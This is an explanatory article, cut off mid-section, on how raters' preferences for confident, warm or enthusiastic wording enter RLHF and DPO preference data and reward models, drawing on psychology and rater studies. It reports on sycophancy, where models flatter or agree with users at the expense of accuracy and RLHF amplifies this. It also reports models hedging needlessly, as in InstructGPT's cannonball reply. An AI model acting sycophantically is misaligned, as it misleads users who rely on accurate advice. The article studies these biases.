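# How Raters' Responses to Tone and Expressiveness Bias Human Feedback Data

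## How do people's ratings train a language model, and where does tone come in?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using people's ratings of the models' answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of writing. This makes it fluent, but it may continue the text of a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on ratings. The raters may be paid workers who compare answers or users who tap a button under a reply.

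Raters respond to an answer's tone as well as its content. Tone mainly consists of assertiveness (how confidently a claim is worded, whether or not it is right), warmth (friendliness, empathy, reassurance or praise for the user) and enthusiasm. If many raters prefer one tone, that preference enters the data the model learns from. The preference is not necessarily a mistake, since a kind or decisive answer can be the better one, and the finished model may not sound different as a result.

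### One comparison, from rater to model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences and fit a second model to them. Finally, they tune the first model to get high scores from the second.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they forgot yesterday's blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to take two today. The model drafts two answers. The flat one reads: "Taking two doses is probably not a good idea. The usual time may be best for the next tablet. If you often miss doses, a pharmacist might be able to help." The warm one reads: "It's good that you checked first! Do not take two. Take your next tablet at the usual time, and if you often miss doses, your pharmacist will be glad to help." Both have 31 words and give the same three pieces of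 advice, but the flat one hedges throughout, while the warm one is confident and kind.

A rater reads two answers and picks one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training became a template for later ones. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To collect comparisons faster, they had each contractor rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These choices are relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other one, and sometimes both are wrong.

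Many such choices make up the preference data, and developers use them to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for each answer. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model. In words: the further one answer's score lies above another's, the more likely a rater is to prefer it, and equal scores mean a coin toss. In symbols, for answers A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

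$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten points to every answer changes nothing.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two tablet answers and 62 choose the warm one. The gap that reproduces this split is the natural logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.49. Both answers give the same advice, so the whole gap comes from tone. This gap is the tone weight in this example, meaning the amount that tone changes a rating or a learned reward when the content stays fixed.

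The reward model gives each answer a single score, so a strength in tone can offset a weakness in substance, and vice versa. If the flat answer also contained a useful warning that raters valued at 0.3 points, the warm answer, without the warning, would still lead by 0.19 points and win about 55% of the time.

Reward models usually train on many thousands of different pairs of answers with one vote each, rather than 100 votes on one pair. Each training step raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the correction is largest where the model had the order badly wrong. If warm answers win somewhat more often than their content would predict, across questions about recipes, taxes and missed tablets, then giving points for warmth improves the reward model's predictions, even if nobody intended it to reward warmth.

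The last step tunes the language model itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines several signals with different weights, including correctness and safety, so a preference for tone is only one influence on the total score. Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts far from its starting behaviour. Optimization pressure is how hard training pushes the model towards reward and away from that starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that more of this pressure can turn a small bias in the reward into a larger one in the model's answers.

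### The same data without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that adjusts the language model directly on the same records of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For each pair, DPO measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become under the tuned model than under a frozen copy of the starting model, does the same for the rejected answer, and widens the difference. The logarithm of each answer's probability ratio between the two models, multiplied by a constant, replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. A vote for the warm tablet answer therefore directly makes its wording more probable relative to the flat one's. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the many models tuned with DPO or a variant. DPO is simpler and takes less computation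 than using a reward model, but it does not by itself correct a bias in the votes.

### Paid raters and users who tap a button

A paid rater typically sees two or more answers to somebody else's question and works to written guidelines. A user typically sees one answer, to a question of their own, and reacts or doesn't. (The line is not perfectly sharp: ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they liked better.)

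Meta's experiment with its Meta AI chatbot illustrates how different the second kind of data is. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart (a "Love Reaction"). Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. Every message without a heart counted as a zero, although in most of those cases the user presumably just moved on. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a chat on a pleasant note.

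There is still an argument for using such data. Paid raters judge by the developer's guidelines, which may not match what the public wants, while users know whether an answer helped them. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active users in the second week. But returning users are not evidence that the advice was sound, and the team cautions that their model for predicting hearts, used alone, would overweight "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". The model also sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because people seldom give hearts to refusals. OpenAI, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in 2025, also found the signal often useful but prone to favour agreeable answers. User feedback therefore looks riskier than paid ratings for studying tone, though tone can sway paid raters too.

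### What the label leaves out

Three raters might all choose the warm tablet answer for different reasons. One finds "do not take two" easier to act on, another enjoys the praise, and the third assumes that someone who writes so firmly must know more about medicine. These differences matter a good deal, but the three choices look identical in the data.

A preference record usually contains the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), timestamps are often included too, but rater identities are unreliable and information about workload or breaks is usually missing. The strength of a preference also tends to be lost. Some early projects let raters answer on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but reduced the result to a win or loss before training the reward model. *Peering Through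 Preferences* (2023) notes that, in one of its examples, a ranking alone does not capture the size of the difference between two answers.

Raters can be paid to explain their choices. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from Nvidia, raters wrote a justification for each choice, averaging 215 characters. For its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the researchers had a language model sort the justifications by the factors they mention. Factors close to helpfulness appeared in 90.1% of justifications, stylistic factors in 5.9%, and factors to do with matching the user's own prompt in 1.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that their instruction to judge substance worked, and it may well have. But a justification contains only what a rater noticed and thought worth writing down, so someone won over by a confident manner could sincerely write "more helpful" or "clearer".

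Two other methods don't rely on what raters report. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the answers before choosing. In one item, about flavourings for beef patties, the reader's attention settled on a strange remark about mayonnaise as a weapon in the chosen answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed existing labels. GPT-4 marked the answers in 15,000 comparisons for 24 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the odds of an answer being chosen. This kind of analysis can reveal patterns across the dataset, but not why a particular rater chose an answer.

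### Random error and a shared tilt

Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers who designed the task agreed only about 60% of the time when picking among four answers.

Much of this disagreement does not bias the average. Tired raters misread a sentence or click the wrong box, but if their mistakes are independent and don't favour either answer, they only add noise. On the tablet question, raters with no preference for either tone would split roughly evenly, and the split would get closer to 50:50 as their number grew.

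Collecting more votes does not remove a tilt that many raters share. If each rater has a 62% chance of choosing the warm answer, 100 votes give an estimate of around 62%, with a standard error of about five percentage points. Ten thousand votes reduce the error to half a point, but the estimate stays around 62%. The extra votes only make the reward model's estimate of the tilt more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about the stress that raters may be under while they work. Theirs is a hypothesis paper and does not measure such an effect, but the arithmetic holds for any tilt in a constant direction, whatever its cause.

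Majority voting can amplify a lean that raters share. If five independent raters judge each pair and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, a 62% lean in each rater becomes a 72% lean in the majority, and the Bradley-Terry gap grows from 0.49 to 0.93 before any language model has been tuned. Recording the share of votes instead of the winner avoids this. The problem hardly arose for InstructGPT, because a single contractor labelled most comparisons.

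High agreement among raters does not rule out a bias toward a certain tone. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So most of what a reward model learns is common to raters. But these results could look the same whether the raters shared a sense of quality or a liking for a certain tone.

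Feedback can also tilt a model towards hedging, and the tilt may come from raters' instructions rather than their instincts. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were partly to blame, though they did not test this. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility (openness about what one does not know). The contractors may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

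### Telling tone apart from its companions

Differences in tone usually come with other differences. A friendlier answer is often longer, since reassurance takes words, and an enthusiastic one may have headings and bullet points. Raters have known biases towards length and certain kinds of formatting, which Lambert considers easier to detect and correct than a bias towards flattery. Words and bullet points can be counted, but a reader or another model has to judge how warm a paragraph is.

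Of the features that accompany tone, agreement with the user is the most easily mistaken for it. Shapira and colleagues define agreement as how strongly an answer endorses the user's stated or implied position, regardless of whether that position is true or morally sound. Sycophancy is the harmful version, in which an answer agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The person who forgot a tablet took no position, so neither answer could agree or disagree. Had they written that they were about to take two and that this was surely fine, an answer could have disagreed warmly, with a gentle "please don't", or agreed curtly, with "yes, fine".

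A finding that raters prefer the friendlier of two chatbots is therefore weak evidence about tone unless the study held length, layout, agreement and content constant. The cleanest way to do this is to rewrite a single answer, as in the tablet pair. But even those two versions differ in both confidence and kindness, so the 62 votes for the warm one could reflect either. Separating the two would take four versions, including one that is kind but hedged and one that is brusque but certain. Even then, confidence can't be fully separated from content, because "probably not a good idea" is a weaker claim than "do not".

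## Do raters mistake confident answers for correct ones?

A reader who asks about taking two tablets may think that a writer who answers "do not take two" knows more than one who answers "probably not a good idea." Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser is better informed and more often right. The heuristic is useful when advisers are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence closely matches their accuracy, but it can mislead when they aren't. For example, a forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains about nine times out of ten after such forecasts.

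Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave the heuristic its name. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In each experiment, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In the third, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought that adviser had made.

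Confidence can backfire once listeners learn that the speaker has made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony. In one, according to the magazine The Psychologist, people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they get evidence of how well it predicts accuracy.

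### Confidence without feedback

Raters seldom get that evidence. In the second experiment of *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 377 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate and could then revise their guess. The researchers set the adviser's confidence and accuracy separately, so a very confident adviser was as likely to be wrong as a hesitant one. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and some never did. The rest could buy that information with one of the lottery tickets they earned for good guesses.

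Without feedback, participants with a confident adviser moved on average 93% of the way from their own guess to the adviser's, compared with 60% for a hesitant adviser. Whether the advice was right made almost no difference. With free feedback, accuracy determined how far people moved, and confidence had no clear effect. These participants also gave their lowest credibility ratings to the adviser who was confident and wrong.

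Participants who had to pay for feedback usually didn't buy it. Those with a confident adviser bought it an average of 0.63 times out of a possible five, compared with 1.58 times for those with a hesitant adviser. So confidence made people more likely to follow advice and less likely to check it. Rating work is probably most like this condition, because raters can often look up a claim, but this takes time, and usually nobody tells them afterwards whether the answer they picked was correct.

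Feedback also matters when the adviser is a chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then had them discuss five with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the consistently right model was no more persuasive. This doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, since the model could use any argument. But it suggests that people didn't realize from several minutes of conversation that the model was always wrong.

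People may also be reluctant to admit that they can't judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in experiments that participants who could ask an AI for advice were much less likely to decline to answer a difficult question than those who could not. If raters behave similarly, some will choose between two answers without a good basis for the choice.

All these experiments measure what people do with advice, whereas preference data record how they rate it, and the two can differ. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human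 advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet the advice had no noticeable effect on donations, which averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. A reward model would learn only from the ratings, so it would still score the chatbot's manner highly.

### An early test with model answers

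Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, examined how assertiveness affects ratings. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, they added an instruction about style that raters did not see. To vary assertiveness, they told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or to be authoritative and persuasive. To vary complexity, they asked for short words suited to a child or the technical vocabulary of an expert.

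Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged 1,500 outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, such as false statements or misrepresentations of the source text. The third scored how assertive and how complex each answer sounded. The people marking errors were therefore not asked about tone, which could have drawn their attention to it.

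The hidden instructions could have changed how many errors the answers contained, as well as how many the crowdworkers noticed. To estimate the true numbers, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples themselves for each error type. By that standard, the crowdworkers missed factual errors and misrepresentations in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

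Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors barely changed with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex answers. Raters were probably not just trusting anything that sounded clever, since they would then have been more lenient towards technical vocabulary too.

It is less clear that the raters took confidence as a sign of knowledge. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers included answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters marked these as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression of an answer and let it influence how they judge particular faults. A timid answer may make a poor impression and therefore seem more error-prone, even if raters never consider what the writer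 knows.

Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness. The correlation was 0.68, so assertiveness statistically accounts for a little under half of the variation in quality scores. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. These correlations don't establish causes. Confidence may make an answer seem better, but a good answer may also sound more confident, and a model with the right information may produce answers that are both good and confident.

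### How much that test can bear

The hidden instructions don't fully solve the problem of causation, because they changed more than tone. The cautious instruction told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, which sometimes changed the content of the answer too. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, Cohere's model Command 52B wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably mark that answer down for giving the wrong recipe, regardless of its tone.

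The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when comparing error rates and report that including them would not change the conclusions much. But if the models mostly refused harder requests, the remaining cautious answers would be to easier ones. That could explain some of the difference in true error rates, though it would not explain why the crowdworkers' estimates moved the other way.

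The benchmark may also be biased, because the researchers labelled the answers themselves and knew what they were testing. They describe their labels as "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". Looking slightly harder than the crowdworkers for mistakes in assertive answers could by itself produce some of the pattern. Factual errors are also hard to agree on. Agreement among the crowdworkers was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Outside fact-checkers who did not know the hypothesis would have provided a stronger benchmark.

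The comparison between models is the most tentative part. At a given quality score, Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others, while Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores by a different method, sounded more modest. Hosking and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that RLHF can raise assertiveness more than quality. But the models also differed in size, developer and training data, and the researchers call for a test that starts from equivalent base models. The comparison does show that raters can score a modest-sounding model highly.

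The study gives fairly good evidence that raters overlook more errors in assertive answers, and weaker evidence that assertiveness by itself raises the overall scores they give. A cleaner test would keep the content of each answer the same and change only how confident the wording sounds.

### Keeping the answer and changing the confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came close to that design. Across two experiments, 301 people estimated how likely a model's answer was to be correct. In the second experiment, the response was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer, and it included a long explanation, a short one or none. Without an explanation, people saw only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is" followed by the answer.

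People's estimates fell at each step from "sure" to "somewhat sure" to "not sure", for all three models and both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations also raised the estimates but didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would rate the right one as more likely to be correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated confidence matched those internal probabilities, people's estimates of whether the models were correct became more accurate. However, people's own answers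 to the questions did not improve, probably because most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model.

An explanation can also make people surer of a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either unaided or with model-written explanations, retrieved passages or both. They were unsure when unaided, but with help their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even for the judgements they got wrong.

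In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". The participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. Raters who can read a whole answer would surely be less extreme, since these participants had almost nothing else to go on. More usefully, the study found that people relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on emphatic ones.

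In further experiments, participants played 50 rounds, saw complete answers and learned each time whether relying on the AI would have been right. When confident wording always went with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones, people learned to interpret the wording almost perfectly. In another version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, although the wording was by then completely reliable. When the AI instead hedged five correct answers early on, participants made the right choice only 66% of the time at first, but 98% of the time afterwards. Each version had only 25 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results suggest that early overconfidence can have a lasting effect on how people interpret a model's wording.

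### What raters' past choices show

Zhou and colleagues also looked for expressions of confidence in four public preference datasets. They found no preference for emphatic certainty, though they had expected one. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones, and plain answers did slightly better than emphatic ones in direct comparisons. Hedges were a clearer disadvantage, appearing in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Hedged answers also did worse than both plain and emphatic answers in direct comparisons.

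These data therefore show a bias against expressed doubt, not in favour of emphasis, which makes sense if readers already take a plain statement as confident. The differences are small, though, and one of the four datasets is synthetic, so the pattern may not come entirely from human choices. Reward models may have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty.

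Counts like these can't show that the raters were wrong, because the hedged answers may have been worse. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how language models word right and wrong answers when nobody asks them to express doubt. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones. A rater therefore has some reason to be suspicious of an answer that includes "I'm not certain."

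But a missing hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. In that test, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The reported figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong, compared with about 40% of those without a hedge. Some of the questions left out information needed to answer them, so error rates on everyday questions may be quite different. Raters who treat a plain statement as a confident one, as Zhou and colleagues' participants did, will still give too much credit to any model that words most of its mistakes as plainly as its correct answers.

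The confidence heuristic is partly justified because hedged answers are in fact wrong more often, so it would be strange to tell raters to ignore hedges altogether. Raters go wrong when they give the cue too much weight, especially when they trust a confident tone instead of checking the answer.

### When a hedge helps and when it costs

A hedge helps a rater most when it appears on an answer that is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that when researchers hedged all of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones, people's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of correct answers went from 79% to 74%, a change that was not statistically significant.

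That experiment relied on knowing exactly which answers were wrong, which no deployed system does. In another condition, the researchers placed the hedges according to a measure of uncertainty. Of the 42 hedges, 29 fell on wrong answers and 13 on right ones. People's average rating of correctness dropped from about 62 to 52 for the wrong answers, as intended, but it dropped further for the right ones, from about 82 to 59. Although the number of answers is small, the results illustrate how a correct answer could lose a comparison because of an unnecessary hedge.

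Wording matters as well as placement. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which a total of 4,806 people received forecasts of uncertain events. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice expressed uncertainty. One exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was the word "probably", which people disliked when a confident-seeming adviser used it to qualify advice.

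In later work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals to numerical forecasts, giving a range that the adviser expects to contain the true value with a stated level of confidence. In all but one of the studies, participants were at least slightly more likely to follow a forecast with an interval than one without. So people don't seem to dislike uncertainty in general. They can use a range or probability to make a decision, whereas an adviser who only says "I'm not sure" mostly gives them a reason to ask someone else.

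These studies dealt with forecasts, where listeners know that nobody can be certain. Raters may be less forgiving of uncertainty in factual answers. "There is a 70% chance that the capital is Port Vila" would strike many people as odd, even if the model answered such questions correctly 70% of the time.

Even detailed information about uncertainty can have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying uncertainty alongside an AI's output. Marking it on individual tokens (words or parts of words) increased people's agreement with the AI, without evidence that it helped them detect errors. Marking it for relations within the output led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, although they did not agree with the AI any more often. The researchers suggest that people may use such displays instead of checking the output themselves. Raters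 who did this could miss errors when the uncertainty estimates are wrong.

Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer a direct answer, because some hedges make an answer less useful. The flat tablet answer calls a double dose "probably not a good idea". If the advice against it is firm, "probably" adds needless doubt and might even encourage someone to take the risk. InstructGPT's reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin had the same fault, because we can predict roughly what will happen to the pumpkin even though we can't predict the exact path of each fragment.

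A less certain answer can be better when the person's question leaves out something important. Suppose the right advice for a missed tablet depends on the medicine and on how many hours have passed. In a useful answer, the assistant would explain this, ask for the name of the medicine and say what to do in the meantime. That answer would sound less certain than a one-line instruction, but it could prevent a mistake. A rater can see why it is better only if they know that the medicine matters or take the time to find out. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that raters are less likely to take that time when the competing answer sounds confident.

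## Do raters prefer warm and enthusiastic answers?

The warm tablet answer opens with "It's good that you checked first!" The sentence adds nothing to the advice, but a rater who likes it may think better of the rest of the answer. In large sets of ratings, raters seem to favor answers with a warm or enthusiastic tone, though usually not by much. Length makes far more difference. Agreeing with the user, which often goes with a friendly tone, also seems to matter more than the tone.

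### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of a person influences judgements of their particular qualities. In its weak form, people who like someone assume the best about qualities they haven't seen. In its strong form, liking someone changes how they judge qualities they can examine for themselves. Both forms could affect raters, who can see how clear an answer is but often can't tell whether it is accurate.

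In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested the strong form by filming two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent in English. In one, he was friendly, respectful towards his students and enthusiastic about his subject. In the other, he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one of the interviews.

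Students rated how much they thought they would like him as a teacher on an eight-point scale, and the warm version averaged 5.48 and the cold one 3.18. They also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which should have been the same in both interviews. Most who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group and to very few of the second. To check that he hadn't simply smiled more in the warm role, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two.

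Most students did not think that how much they liked the man in the interview had affected their other ratings of him. Those who saw the cold interview reported the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Raters may likewise not notice that a friendly tone affected their ratings, so their written explanations could leave it out.

The experiment doesn't isolate tone, because the two versions of the instructor also described different teaching methods. A student could reasonably prefer the one who welcomed discussion, although that doesn't explain why students found the instructor's accent irritating in the other version. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, researchers instead told some people that a lecturer was warm and others that he was cold. Those who expected him to be warm judged him a more effective teacher.

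Raters judge a text and usually know nothing about a person behind it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to this situation. Male students judged an essay more favourably if they believed its author was an attractive woman rather than an unattractive one, especially when the essay was poor. If warmth worked the same way, it would help weak answers most, but the experiment varied the supposed author's looks, not the essay's tone.

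### The Dr Fox lectures

A more famous study tested the opposite case, a lively delivery with no content. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) had a professional actor, introduced as Dr Fox, give a humorous and engaging but nonsensical lecture on game theory and the education of doctors. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lecture*, reports that the audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and administrators gave him extremely favourable ratings, and that nine people said they had read his publications. Naftulin and colleagues concluded that students' satisfaction might reflect little more than an illusion of having learned.

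Critics soon pointed out that the study had no control group and that its audiences were professionals rather than students. Dr Fox was also introduced as a world expert, which could have impressed people regardless of his manner. The questionnaire used positive statements with yes-or-no answers, and people tend to agree with statements whatever their content.

Four decades later, Peer and Babad showed the original film to university students for *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). In different versions of the study, they reversed the wording of the questions, warned students about the tendency to agree, left out the flattering introduction and tried the lecture on a class that had studied game theory. The students still rated it favourably. But when Peer and Babad added a question about whether they had learned anything, almost all indicated that they had not. FORRT's replication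 database entry, *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, lists the outcome as mixed, which seems fair because the high ratings replicated but the illusion of learning did not.

So the same students would praise a lecture and admit that it had taught them nothing, depending on what they were asked. This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that enjoyment doesn't automatically distort every other judgement. But preference data mostly come from asking raters which answer is better overall, which seems closer to the question on which students rated Dr Fox highly.

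### Warmth in measured doses

A large chatbot trial found a similar split. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) created five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They added a pattern called a steering vector to the model's internal activity, or subtracted it, in varying amounts. This gives finer control than an instruction to be friendly, and users can't easily override it in conversation.

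The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version of the model for four weeks of short weekday conversations. After every conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points (95% confidence interval about −1.9 to 2.3), so any effect of warmth on how helpful the model seemed was very small.

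Participants liked the moderately warm versions best and reacted less well to the most intense one. They found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed partly because people got bored with the warm versions and partly because they grew to like the cold ones.

Feedback data usually come from brief encounters, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour. Counting return visits might not correct this error, because users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month even as their enjoyment declined.

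The trial has two limitations as evidence about tone. First, steering the model to be warmer also made it joke, disclose things about itself and claim to have lived experience, and participants may have disliked the most intense version partly because of those claims. Second, each participant used only one version, so nobody chose between a warm answer and a cold one, which is what raters do.

### What people rewarded in the PRISM ratings

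Side-by-side ratings offer a more direct test. PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023 whose participants typed an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four language models and scored each one from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these answers, which came from 21 models and were scored by 1,396 participants.

A simple comparison of warm and cold answers across the dataset could mislead, because some participants are generous and some prompts invite warmth. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore compared only answers to the same prompt, using this regression:

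$$s = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the score of one answer. The term $\alpha$ covers whatever the answers in a conversation have in common, including the topic and how generously the participant scores. Each $x_k$ is a feature of the text, such as its length, measured relative to the other answers in that conversation. Its coefficient $\beta_k$ is the change in score, in points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature when the other features are equal. The terms $\mu$ and $\pi$ account for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error.

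Length had the largest coefficient, at 5.56 points. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" were associated with a loss of 2.14 points. Positive sentiment was associated with a gain of only 0.19 points, and validation phrases such as "great question" or "thank you for sharing" with a gain of 0.09. Both gains are tiny compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. Warnings and caveats also made almost no difference, at 0.05 points.

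Longer answers may contain more useful information, so wordiness alone may not explain all of the 5.56 points. In later turns of a conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the coefficient for length fell to 1.84, still about ten times the opening-turn figure for positive sentiment.

However, the regression may understate the effect of warmth. If participants prefer one model because it is consistently friendlier than the others, the regression attributes that preference to the model rather than to warmth. If kindness takes extra words, some of its effect is attributed to length. The measures of warmth are also crude. The sentiment score comes from fixed rules about vocabulary, and the count of validation phrases misses kind remarks that aren't on its list, such as the praise in the tablet answer. The list also includes "you are right", which expresses agreement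 as well as warmth. The results are therefore good evidence that stock pleasantries did little to raise an answer's score in PRISM, but weaker evidence about warmth in general.

### Fans and critics of effusiveness

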